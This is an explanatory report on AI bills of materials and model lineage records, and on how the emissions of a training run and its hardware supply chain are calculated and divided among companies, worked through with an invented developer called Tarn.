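Tarn could not trace the flood article back to its reporter because each organization in the chain recorded only the previous step. A bill of materials can solve this problem because it lists what went into a product, and each company can pass it on with the product. Manufacturers have long used such lists. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, where they came from and what they depend on. When someone finds a flaw in a component, users can search their SBOMs for the programs that contain it. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) dates the SBOM to 2018, when a US government agency formalized it.

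An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds datasets, model weights and training details to a software bill of materials. It contains some of the same information as a model card, but in fixed fields that software can search and compare.

### What the two formats can record

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organization OWASP. CycloneDX has covered AI models since June 2023. SPDX 3.0 added 36 fields for AI systems and datasets, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025).

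| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Type, size, collection method and preprocessing | A short description in the model's record, or a separate entry for each dataset |
| Parent models | A labeled link between two models' entries | A list of "ancestors", which may have AIBOMs of their own |
| Energy | Separate figures for training and for running the model | Energy and CO2 for each activity, with the electricity supplier |
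| Training hardware | No dedicated field | A "device" entry, such as an Nvidia H100, linked to the training steps |
| Compute provider | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Origin of the chips | No dedicated field | The device's manufacturer and supplier |

A developer can still name its compute provider in SPDX or CycloneDX by adapting a more general field. SPDX has a field for the platform or infrastructure used to build a piece of software. In CycloneDX, the developer could list the cloud company as the supplier of a device or add a custom property. But another company's software wouldn't be set up to read the compute provider from those places.

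Company names in these records can also mislead. An example in OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer of the Qwen-7B model because it developed the model, and Hugging Face as the supplier because it hosts the files. Neither entry identifies whose machines trained the model.

Newer versions of SPDX and CycloneDX should make it easier to record where chips came from. In January, SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate for SPDX 3.1, which covers hardware, services and supply chains. OWASP planned to release CycloneDX 2.0 in the fall of 2026. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, a record will be able to trace a device's materials from mining to assembly and list the region and responsible company for each step.

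The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have also published a list of minimum contents for AIBOMs. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* reports that the list has seven categories, one of which covers the physical and virtual infrastructure an AI system requires. That wording could refer to the machines that run the finished system rather than those that trained it. The guidance is also voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

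### A sample record

Suppose Tarn takes Heron-8B, an open model from another invented company, and trains it further on news articles using H100s rented from Alder Cloud. The record below uses a simplified CycloneDX format.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "model": {
    "name": "Tarn-Brief",
    "manufacturer": "Tarn",
    "hash": "SHA-256: 7c1e...b904",
    "ancestors": ["Heron-8B"],
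    "datasets": ["news-mix, version 3"],
    "energy": "fine-tuning, 9000 kWh"
  },
  "training": {
    "device": "H100",
    "manufacturer": "Nvidia",
    "supplier": "Alder Cloud"
  }
}
```

The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A customer who downloads Tarn-Brief can recalculate the hash and compare it with the record.

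The hash doesn't protect the record itself, since someone could replace both the model and the hash. Tarn therefore signs the record with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text.

Companies and programs can also sign attestations, like those that chips produce about themselves. For Tarn-Brief, an attestation might record the hashes of the files used in a particular training job and the hash of the model that the job produced.

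The hash and signature don't guarantee that the record is true. If Tarn had trained the model at Birch but written "Alder Cloud", by mistake or to hide the deal, both would still pass every check. They would also pass if Tarn had left out a second dataset. The signature does make Tarn accountable, because Tarn can't easily deny having made the statement.

A correctly formatted record can also be wrong. The CycloneDX guide has a sample entry in which an activity uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from natural gas and emits 31.22 tons of CO2 equivalent. At a typical 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would be about 0.16 kilograms, so the sample figure is almost 200,000 times too high. The entry only illustrates the format, but software that checked just the format would accept the same figures from a real developer.

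### Producing the record during training

Having someone other than the developer write a record can make it more trustworthy. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that writes the record automatically. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform runs the training in an isolated software environment called a container. It then calculates hashes of the files, signs an attestation that links the inputs to the outputs, and produces a signed CycloneDX record.

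The platform observes the input files, the settings, the software environment, the computing resources used and the resulting model. If a developer later swaps the dataset or edits the model, the hashes no longer match. The platform can't determine whether a valid dataset contains deliberately harmful examples, or whether the developer had the right to use it.

Users of the record have to trust whoever runs the platform. A single key signs everything, so anyone who stole it could forge records. A developer who broke out of the container could also interfere with the process, so the platform doesn't let developers run their own code. It offers only approved procedures for classification and regression, which are much simpler tasks than training a language model.

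The researchers tested the platform on a machine with a consumer graphics card. Producing a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, while training took between 13 and 231 seconds. This added about 3% to the training time of the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% to that of the longest.

Hashing takes longer for larger files, so a frontier model would need more than a fraction of a second, but the time would still be manageable. Ten trillion tokens of text, the minimum Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, would fill about 40 terabytes at four bytes a token. A computer hashing one gigabyte a second would finish in about 11 hours, and several computers could share the work.

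The ban on custom code is a much bigger obstacle, because frontier developers write their own training software. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could eventually allow more custom code by isolating it and attesting to what ran. But a developer that ran such a platform itself would again be vouching for its own work, so the researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform instead.

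### What nearly 98,000 generated records contained

Most existing models have no record from their training, so some tools compile an AIBOM afterward from public documents. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used OWASP's generator to do this for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each.

The generator scores each record out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and calculates:

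Category score = fields present ÷ fields in the category × category weight

It adds up the five scores and then reduces the total by up to 25% if too many critical or important fields are missing.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields of the format | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
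| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

The records averaged 57 points before deductions and 54.3 after. Final scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. These scores make the records look more informative than they are, because the 20 points for required fields include credit for details such as the format's name and a serial number, which the generator fills in itself.

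The individual fields are more revealing:

| Field | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| License | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a paper | 14% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Energy | 0.02% (19 records) |

Nearly every record had a description, but all except 211 were placeholders. None of the 19 records with an energy entry gave a quantity. The study's list of fields includes neither the training hardware nor the compute provider, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whose chips trained a model.

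Some of the gaps probably come from the generator rather than the developers. Eleven fields, including intended use and information about training, were missing from every record, yet it is unlikely that none of the almost 98,000 repositories described what its model was for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect the results. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in a similar tool, which missed OLMo 2's energy use.

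Erfan and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private models. The percentages don't carry over to closed frontier models, where information is missing for different reasons. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model may not know what data went into the original. OpenAI or Anthropic could fill in far more of the fields from its own files, but may have commercial or legal reasons not to. The format is still a weak guarantee for frontier models, because a developer could publish a valid AIBOM that omits everything an outsider wants to know.

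### Why a model's ancestry is harder to record than a software build

A build turns source code into a working program. If the build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it from the same code and get an identical file, so a different hash is a sign of tampering.

Retraining a model with the same data and code produces different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that chips may add up the same numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these differences build up over millions of steps. A mismatch in weights therefore doesn't prove that the recorded data or code is wrong. An attacker who controlled the training cluster could also produce a harmful model with a valid attestation.

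Cesarano and Monperrus propose verifying as many steps as possible by repeating them and comparing hashes. This works for steps such as cleaning the data or compressing the finished model, which can give identical results each time. Only the training would then depend on an attestation.

Models also have more complicated lineages than most programs. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, so the result derives from both. A distilled model depends on its teacher model and on the prompts given to the teacher. Compressed copies often circulate under the original's name even though they behave slightly differently.

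AIBoMGen uses in-toto, an existing attestation system, to list a dataset and a base model as inputs to the same job. Cesarano and Monperrus's argument that existing attestation systems can't represent derivations with several parents therefore seems too strong. It is harder to record what each input contributed and to connect records that different companies hold.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody had a list of those models and no software could produce one.

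### Model Maps

In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct such connections from public documents, mainly technical reports and research papers. They traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand. Each map links datasets, benchmarks, websites and other models to the finished model. They distinguished 13 kinds of link, including training on a dataset, generating data with a model and using one model to grade another.

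Together the maps contain 1,161 items and 2,778 links, and some items are nine steps from the finished model. A second researcher checked a sample of 285 links and agreed almost completely with the first researcher's classifications. The researchers stopped following a path when they reached a website, a commercial AI service, an unknown source or another general-purpose model, so the full ancestry is larger than the maps show.

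The map of the open model OLMo 3 has 681 items, while the maps of the closed models Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and GPT-4 have 115, 56 and 38. The difference reflects how much the developers disclosed, so a small map doesn't mean that little went into the model. Of the 56 items in Claude 4's map, 23 are benchmarks, which Anthropic used to test the model.

Tracing suppliers back several steps revealed facts that a list of direct suppliers would miss. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their license. But they used prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, some of which came from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. Hong and colleagues describe this as a potential license violation, but whether it is one is a legal question that can't be settled from the map.

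The maps cover data and models but not chips or cloud providers. They also don't measure influence, so a link may stand for a large part of the training data or a handful of examples.

### Signed claims that keep details secret

Developers of closed models are unlikely to publish a complete map. As an alternative, Cesarano and Monperrus propose "lineage attestations", which are signed claims that confirm a property of a model's ancestry without revealing the details behind it.

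For Tarn-Brief, an auditor could inspect Heron-8B's training data in private and sign a claim that the model, identified by its hash, was not trained on a certain pirated library. Alder could sign a second claim that Tarn used its H100s for a particular job, without giving the price or the number of chips. Tarn could sign a third that links Heron-8B to Tarn-Brief. A customer could then check all three signatures and follow the hashes from one model to the next without seeing any dataset or contract.

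Companies still lack a common way to describe merging, distillation and other complicated steps. They also have not agreed on what each of them should attest to, in how much detail, and who may see it. CycloneDX 2.0 could help with the first problem because it is designed to attach an author and evidence to each claim, so a supplier's claim and an auditor's conflicting one could appear in the same document.

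Agreeing on what to disclose will be harder because of confidential contracts and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that some disclosures will need pressure from regulators or customers. Governments could apply that pressure as buyers by making such records a condition of purchase. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) sets out ways to increase the supply of AIBOMs and the demand for them.

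Signed claims are also limited by what the signer knows. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements generated by Claude 3, because its crawler had accidentally collected Claude 3's text from the web. Before that discovery, Anthropic could have signed a false claim in good faith that Claude 4 had not been trained on Claude 3's output.

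## Calculating the emissions of a training run and its supply chain

AI bills of materials almost never include a model's energy use, so an outsider usually has to calculate the model's emissions from the number of chips, the electricity they used and whatever the chipmakers have published about manufacturing.

Emissions are measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Operational emissions come from generating the electricity that the hardware uses. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and the buildings that house it.

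### One training run in three companies' accounts

Large companies generally report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three scopes. Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025) applies these scopes to a cloud provider. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products.

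Suppose Alder Cloud installs 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips and Tarn rents them to train a model. TSMC made the processors.

| Source of emissions | TSMC's accounts | Alder's accounts | Tarn's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases that escape while TSMC makes the chips | Scope 1 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Electricity for TSMC's plant | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Electricity for the chips during training | Scope 3 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
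| Diesel for Alder's backup generators | Not counted | Scope 1 | Scope 3 |

Everything in Tarn's column is Scope 3, so a developer that rents its hardware can truthfully report very low Scope 1 and 2 emissions while training very large models. Chip designers are in a similar position. According to Trellis' *NVIDIA's top ESG priority*, the emissions from Nvidia's own operations and energy use are tiny compared with those from making and running its chips. Nvidia (2025) reports Scopes 1 and 2 and the upstream part of Scope 3, which covers its suppliers, so its total excludes the electricity customers use to run its chips.

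The electricity for training appears in all three companies' accounts, so adding their totals would count it three times. Dividing the emissions among the companies requires a separate rule, because the scopes aren't meant for that.

Which company reports the electricity under Scope 2 depends on who operates the machines. Nvidia's own accounts include space it leases in other companies' data centers, and Amazon's include such space where Amazon controls the server racks. If Tarn leased a hall from Alder and ran the machines itself, the electricity would move from Alder's Scope 2 to Tarn's.

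### Emissions from electricity

The usual estimate of operational emissions is a single multiplication:

Operational emissions = number of chips × hours × power per chip × facility overhead × grid intensity

Facility overhead is the data center's PUE, which accounts for cooling and other building services. Grid intensity is the amount of CO2e that power plants emit for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they supply to the local grid.

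Suppose Tarn's run lasts 90 days, or 2,160 hours, and each chip draws 1 kilowatt, the B200's maximum. The overhead is 1.2 and the grid intensity is 0.4 kilograms of CO2e per kWh:

10,000 chips × 2,160 hours × 1 kW = 21.6 million kWh

21.6 million kWh × 1.2 = 25.92 million kWh

25.92 million kWh × 0.4 kg = 10,368 tonnes (metric tons) of CO2e

Location can change this result more than any other factor. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) used a grid intensity of 0.09 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for a run in France in 2022, which would reduce Tarn's emissions to 2,333 tonnes. An earlier study of the same run used 0.057 kilograms, which would give 1,477 tonnes. The lower figure left out power-line losses and France's electricity trade with its neighbors.

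Emissions estimates also depend on the overhead assumed for the building. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental footprint, notes that researchers commonly assume an overhead of 1.5 to 1.8, while some calculations ignore it. Tarn's emissions would be 15,552 tonnes with an overhead of 1.8, but 8,640 tonnes if the overhead were ignored.

Calculations based on the chip's power alone also leave out the rest of the server. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* states that a board with eight H100s typically uses 5.6 kilowatts, or 0.7 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's figures imply that a data center needs about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power for each H100, including processors, memory and networking. If the same ratio held for Tarn's chips, the run would emit about 21,000 tonnes. The true figure is probably lower, because Epoch AI's number is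 for peak capacity rather than average use.

Emissions figures can also help reveal a data center's location. Dividing a developer's published emissions by its published energy use gives the carbon intensity of the electricity grid, which narrows down the possible regions. The Allen Institute's figures for OLMo 2, 131 megawatt-hours of energy and about 52 tonnes of emissions, imply about 0.4 kilograms per kWh. According to *From Cradle to Cloud*, some calculations use the average US grid intensity to avoid revealing where the data centers are. This protects the location but makes the emissions figure less accurate.

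### Emissions from making the hardware

A training run uses up only part of a chip's working life, so it receives only part of the chip's embodied emissions:

Embodied emissions = number of chips × embodied emissions per chip × share of working life used

Share of working life used = hours of the run ÷ (lifetime in hours × fraction of time in use)

Nvidia puts the footprint of a board with eight B200s at 2,274 kilograms of CO2e, or 284.25 kilograms per chip. If the chips last three years and are always in use, each provides 26,280 hours of work, and Tarn's run takes up 8.22% of them:

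10,000 chips × 284.25 kg × 8.22% ≈ 234 tonnes of CO2e

This is about 2% of the run's total emissions. If the chips lasted six years, the manufacturing emissions attributed to the run would fall to 117 tonnes. If they lasted three years but stood idle half the time, the amount would rise to 467 tonnes, because the same manufacturing emissions would be spread over fewer hours of work.

The 2% is too low for the hardware as a whole because Nvidia's figure covers only the board, leaving out the server's main processors, storage, network switches and racks, and the building. The share also rises with cleaner electricity, as more of a data center's remaining emissions then depend on chip and memory makers. With the French intensity of 0.09 kilograms, the same 234 tonnes would be 9% of the total. Falk and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Meta's systems that put embodied emissions at about half of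 the total for large machine-learning tasks, after taking renewable energy into account.

### Life cycle assessment

Figures like Nvidia's come from life cycle assessment, a standardized method for calculating a product's environmental impacts. The practitioner first decides what the result should describe, such as one chip or one complete training run. They then compile an inventory of the materials and energy each process uses and the waste and emissions it produces. Finally, they use published factors to convert the inventory into impacts, such as kilograms of CO2e.

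The system boundary determines which processes an assessment counts. A "cradle-to-gate" assessment begins with mining the raw materials and ends when the product leaves the factory. A "cradle-to-grave" assessment adds delivery, use and disposal. Nvidia's product footprints are cradle-to-gate because its customers use the boards in very different ways. Amazon also counts the delivery of racks to its data centers but leaves out the disposal of hardware. Two correct figures for the same chip can differ because they cover different parts of its life.

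Falk and colleagues used the "attributional" approach, which assigns existing impacts to a product or activity. Under this approach, Tarn's run is assigned its 234 tonnes even if Alder would have bought the same chips without Tarn. A "consequential" assessment would estimate how total emissions would change if developers trained more models.

### Taking apart an Nvidia A100

Developers used the A100 more than any other chip for large training runs between its release in 2020 and late 2023. Falk and colleagues obtained broken A100s from cloud providers and separated the parts into five groups: the casing, the copper heatsink, the circuit board, the power regulators, and the processor with its memory. They dissolved the packaging of some smaller chips in hot sulfuric acid to measure the area of the silicon inside, which is a good guide to the energy needed to make it.

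They then ground up every group except the casing, heated the pieces to 500°C to destroy the plastics, and dissolved what remained in acids. An instrument identified the metals and other elements in the solution from the light they gave off, and measured the amount of each.

This showed what a finished A100 contains, but not how much electricity the factories used or how much material they wasted. Falk and colleagues took most of the data on manufacturing processes from commercial databases and estimated the material losses. Their total was 127.6 kilograms of CO2e per card from cradle to gate, or 141 kilograms with delivery and disposal.

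They calculated 16 kinds of impact:

- climate change, ozone depletion, smog, acidification and particulate matter;
- ionizing radiation, cancer-related toxicity, other human toxicity and freshwater ecotoxicity;
- excess nutrients in fresh water, in the sea and on land;
- land use, water use, and depletion of fossil fuels and of minerals and metals.

Falk and colleagues applied the results to two models, BLOOM and GPT-4. BLOOM's developers trained the open language model in France for about 1.08 million chip-hours. For GPT-4, Falk and colleagues used unofficial estimates of about 57 million chip-hours in Iowa. An error in the chip-hour estimate would change GPT-4's total impact but not the percentages below, because the formulas multiply both electricity use and manufacturing by the same number of hours.

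| Impact | Main stage for GPT-4 in Iowa | Main stage for BLOOM in France |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Use, 96.8% | Use, 86.9% |
| Fossil fuel depletion | Use, 96.2% | Use, 98.5% |
| Excess nutrients on land | Use, about 97% | Use, 90.1% |
| Cancer-related toxicity | Manufacturing, 94.5% | Manufacturing, 99.6% |
| Minerals and metals | Manufacturing, 71.2% | Manufacturing, 85.1% |

The use stage had the largest impact in 10 of the 16 impact categories for GPT-4, and manufacturing had the largest in the other six. For BLOOM, use was the largest in 11. Fossil fuel depletion was high even with France's mostly nuclear electricity because the method counts uranium as a fossil resource. Disposal mattered most for freshwater ecotoxicity, where it caused about 35% of BLOOM's impact.

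The processor and its memory accounted for about 82% of the greenhouse gas emissions from manufacturing, which points to chip and memory plants as the main source. The heatsink accounted for 91% of the cancer-related toxicity and 80% of the depletion of minerals and metals, mainly because it is nearly all copper. An investigator who traced only the companies with the highest carbon emissions would miss the mines and smelters that supply this copper.

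The assessment can't show who bears the toxic effects, because its figures don't distinguish severe exposure in one place from slight exposure of many people. Falk and colleagues note that chip factories are mostly in East and Southeast Asia, while the people who benefit most from AI often live elsewhere. To connect the harm to particular communities, researchers would need to know which plants and mines supplied the chip.

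The results also depend on how long the chips last. Falk and colleagues assumed three years of constant use at the A100's maximum of 400 watts, not counting cooling. If the chips lasted only one year, the cancer-related toxicity of a training run would roughly triple. Keeping chips busy spreads their manufacturing emissions over more work, but the heat can wear them out sooner.

Taking the card apart to measure its elements raised the manufacturing estimate for climate change by only 1.8%, compared with 33% for minerals and metals. Falk and colleagues see their carbon estimate of 141 kilograms as support for an earlier estimate of 150 kilograms. But when they used another database for the processor and memory, the climate figure differed by about 50%, so the estimate depends on the choice of database far more than the close agreement between 141 and 150 suggests.

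### Three sources of hardware data

Few companies can take apart every component they buy. The simplest alternative is to multiply spending by an industry average:

Embodied emissions = amount spent × average emissions per dollar in that industry

Estimating emissions from spending requires only an invoice and can in principle cover the whole supply chain. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that an industry's average emissions per dollar can mislead when its products are very different. Prices also distort the estimate. If a shortage doubled the price of a B200, its calculated emissions would double too, even though the factory had made the chip in the same way. If a supplier switched to clean electricity, its customers' calculated emissions would not change unless its prices did.

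Component models instead estimate emissions from the hardware's individual parts. Frost, Sousa and Aspauza describe Microsoft's method, called CHEM, in *How Microsoft is advancing embodied carbon measurement at scale for Azure hardware*. Microsoft takes each server's parts list and the suppliers' declarations of what each part contains, and software matches every material to a manufacturing process in a database. For chips, Microsoft uses a semiconductor plant model from imec, a Belgian research center, and adjusts it for the chip's size, the manufacturing technology, the share of usable chips and the plant's local electricity.

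Matching materials to processes by hand could take more than 100 hours per server, so automation made the method practical for thousands of designs. CHEM now covers more than 97% of Microsoft's cloud server racks, though this figure is not the share of emissions that suppliers measured. Where a part's materials are unknown, the software suggests a similar part and a specialist chooses a substitute.

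Amazon combines component models with spending. It generally prefers the most detailed method its data allows:

1. It models the part from its materials, dimensions and manufacturing processes.
2. It extrapolates from similar parts, for example using a drive's storage capacity.
3. It multiplies the part's weight by an average for its category.
4. It multiplies the part's cost by an industry average.

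For a board with several GPUs, Amazon calculates:

Board emissions = number of GPUs × (processor + heatsink + memory + substrate) + main board + main board's heatsink

The substrate is the layer that connects the processor to the board. Amazon estimates the memory's emissions by multiplying its size in gigabytes by the average emissions per gigabyte. It scores each estimate for quality and uses the best one available. If Amazon knows too little about a whole rack, it uses a machine-learning model to predict the rack's emissions from features such as its weight, cost and number of servers. In October 2025, Amazon estimated less than 30% of its server racks' embodied emissions this way.

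The third source is the manufacturer. Nvidia commissioned the engineering firm WSP to assess two of its boards, and outside reviewers checked the assessments:

| | H100 board | B200 board |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 1,312 kg CO2e | 2,274 kg CO2e |
| Emissions per GPU | 164 kg | 284 kg |
| From memory | 546 kg (42%) | 1,123 kg (49%) |
| From processors and other chips | 332 kg (25%) | 643 kg (28%) |
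| From cooling parts | 230 kg (18%) | 267 kg (12%) |

The B200 board's footprint is 73% larger, but its rated 8-bit speed is 2.25 times as high, so its embodied emissions per unit of computing capacity are about 23% lower. Emissions from memory doubled, mainly because the newer board has more than twice as much. A buyer who wanted to reduce the board's footprint would therefore need memory makers such as SK Hynix, as well as TSMC, to cut their emissions.

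A manufacturer's figure has an advantage over an outsider's model because the manufacturer knows its own parts list and can ask its suppliers for data, but others can't reproduce it. Falk and colleagues object that Nvidia disclosed too little about its hardware specifications, assumptions and calculations for others to verify its figure. The outside review makes major errors less likely, but readers still have only a short summary.

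### Where suppliers' own data is missing

Nvidia says it collected data directly from suppliers for components that make up over 90% of the B200 board's weight. Weight is a poor measure of coverage because a copper heatsink weighs far more than a memory chip. Nvidia lists processors, circuit boards and cooling parts among the components with supplier data but doesn't mention memory, the largest source of emissions at almost half the total. The estimate for memory may therefore depend mainly on general databases.

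The gaps in emissions data are larger further up the supply chain. Frost and colleagues report that the most important sources of emissions can be up to five steps from Microsoft. They want better data on the suppliers of its suppliers, including the makers of the very pure chemicals that chip plants use. Those companies may have no contract with Microsoft and may treat their energy use as a trade secret. Data on specialized parts can also be missing. Falk and colleagues found no suitable manufacturing data for the A100's power regulators and treated their own estimate as a minimum.

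Google has better access to information about its TPUs. Falk and colleagues describe a 2025 study of those chips by Schneider and colleagues as the most comprehensive collection of primary data on AI hardware manufacturing. But the study covers only carbon and only Google's hardware, so its figures can't be applied directly to Nvidia's chips.

Agreement between companies' estimates can also be misleading, because Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all use imec's data for chip manufacturing and the ecoinvent database for other materials. An error in either source could affect all three. Falk and colleagues found the 50% difference when they replaced their database with imec's.

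Companies also lack detailed common rules for calculating these emissions. AWS says existing standards are too general for computer hardware, so operators can get different results for similar machines. Amazon and Microsoft are helping to develop more specific rules through the Open Compute Project, a nonprofit that promotes open hardware designs. Shared rules would make footprints easier to compare, but companies would still lack measurements from memory plants and chemical companies.

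### Stages that few studies measure

Even an exact footprint for every chip would cover only part of a model's life cycle. *From Cradle to Cloud* divides the life cycle into eight stages and counts how many of its 61 works, published between 2019 and 2025, analyze each stage. A work can count toward several stages.

| Stage | Works that analyze it |
|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | 20 |
| Data center construction and equipment | 25 |
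| Dataset creation | 5 |
| Experiments before the final run | 8 |
| Final training run | 31 |
| Adaptation after training | 0 |
| Inference | 36 |
| Disposal | 8 |

These counts measure researchers' attention, not emissions. They also overstate coverage of buildings, because most of the 25 works include the data center only as an overhead on electricity use. Few estimate the emissions from making its concrete, steel and cooling equipment. Fewer than a fifth of the works report water use at any stage.

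Experiments are probably the most serious omission for a frontier model. The review cites evidence that experiments can use as much computing power as the final run or more, and an outside analysis that found they used most of OpenAI's compute. If Tarn's experiments used as much electricity as its final run, its operational emissions would double to 20,736 tonnes. The review warns that leaving out experiments can understate emissions by several orders of magnitude, which may be true for some automated searches through many model designs. Its evidence on large language models supports a much smaller correction.

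None of the works treats adaptation as a separate stage. Adapting a model once may take much less energy than the original training, but thousands of companies can adapt the same open model. The combined emissions from these adaptations could exceed those of the original run without appearing in the developer's figures.

Creating a dataset involves crawling the web, storing the pages and filtering them, sometimes with another AI model. The teams that built large public datasets such as LAION-5B reported the size and quality of their data but not the energy they used to produce it. In the flood article example, Common Crawl, the university team and the makers of the larger dataset all used electricity before Tarn downloaded anything. Unless they included their energy figures with the files, Tarn would have to guess at this part of its Scope 3 emissions. Synthetic data adds the electricity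 used by the model that generated it, which may run in a data center unknown to the buyer.

The review suggests that dataset makers should measure how much energy each processing job uses, how much data they move, and how much they store and for how long. They could then include those figures in the dataset's bill of materials, so that every developer who uses the dataset has them.

Disposal usually accounts for only a few percent of hardware's climate impact, but its share of toxic pollution and lost metals can be much larger. Researchers rarely report whether operators resold, recycled or threw away particular machines. Falk and colleagues had to use the same disposal data for France and the United States. Their databases covered only legal waste treatment, so their results would not show any extra harm from chips dumped illegally.

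## Dividing emissions among suppliers, customers and models

Tarn's 90-day run at Alder used 25.92 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, and generating it emitted 10,368 tonnes of CO2e. Several companies could each correctly report all, part or none of those emissions. How much each one reports depends on allocation, the rule for dividing shared emissions among users, products or models.

### Dividing a data center among its customers

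Suppose a bank rented another 10,000 B200 chips at the same site for the same 90 days, but its lighter work drew half as much power. The bank's chips caused 5,184 tonnes of emissions, bringing the total for the two customers to 15,552 tonnes. If Alder metered each customer's racks, it would assign Tarn the full 10,368 tonnes.

Amazon uses a different method. It starts from the total for a cluster, usually one of its cloud regions, and divides it in three steps:

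1. From cluster to racks. Amazon divides the emissions from electricity, fuel and buildings among its types of server rack according to their planned power draw, which is the average power it expects a rack to need at busy times. It then adds a month's share of the emissions from making the racks.
2. From racks to services. Each cloud service receives a share of a rack's emissions that matches its share of the rack's use, measured for example in computing hours or gigabytes of storage.
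3. From services to customers. If a service has its own racks, Amazon divides its emissions by each customer's usage. If it runs on other services' racks, Amazon uses "equivalent revenue", a measure of what each customer's usage would cost without discounts.

Dividing emissions by planned power draw would assign Tarn and the bank 7,776 tonnes each, because they used the same type of rack for the same number of hours. This method doesn't reflect how hard Tarn's chips worked. It also weakens the reward for efficiency. If the bank rewrote its software and saved 1,000 tonnes, its own figure would fall by only 500, and Tarn's would fall by the same amount.

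Idle chips also draw power. The computing-sector guidance that Amazon follows assigns emissions from reserve capacity to the users of the service it supports. If Alder kept 5,000 spare chips at the site, each idling at a quarter of full power, they would add 1,296 tonnes, and Tarn's share would rise to 8,424 tonnes. Customers benefit from the spare machines but have no say in how many Alder keeps.

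If customers use racks or regions in their first year less than older ones, Amazon spreads the extra emissions over everyone in the world who uses that type of rack. Some of the emissions from Alder's idle chips could then appear in the accounts of customers on other continents.

If Alder instead divided the emissions in proportion to what each customer paid, and a negotiated discount cut Tarn's bill to a third of all customer payments, Tarn's share would fall to 5,184 tonnes. Amazon avoids this problem by leaving discounts out of equivalent revenue.

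| Alder's rule | Tarn's share (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Metered power | 10,368 |
| Chip-hours | 7,776 |
| Chip-hours, with spare chips included | 8,424 |
| Actual bills | 5,184 |

Manufacturing emissions must also be divided over time. Amazon spreads a rack's emissions evenly over six years and a building's over 50. It assigns none to a rack after six years, even if the rack is still in service, and if it retires a rack early, it keeps counting the monthly share until the six years are over. This method would assign Tarn's run 117 tonnes for making the boards if they were new, but none if they were seven years old.

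If a gap in its records leaves some emissions unassigned, Amazon divides them among customers in proportion to the emissions already assigned to each. The shares therefore always add up to the total, whether or not each one is accurate.

### Spreading a training run over its use

Tarn's customers may want to know how much the training run adds to each answer they receive. The run adds about 1 gram of CO2e per answer if the model answers 10 billion requests before Tarn retires it, and about 0.1 gram if it answers 100 billion.

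Tarn doesn't need this calculation for its annual accounts, because the GHG Protocol's corporate standard doesn't spread emissions over future years. Per-request figures are for buyers who want to compare models. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues identify three choices behind such a figure: which emissions count as training, which unit of use to divide them by, and how much use to expect. The researchers all work for Amazon, which sells computing power to developers.

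The emissions figure for the open model BLOOM varies fivefold depending on what is counted. Counting only the power its chips drew while working on the final run gives 24.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Adding idle servers, shared infrastructure, manufacturing, failed runs and experiments gives 123.8 tonnes.

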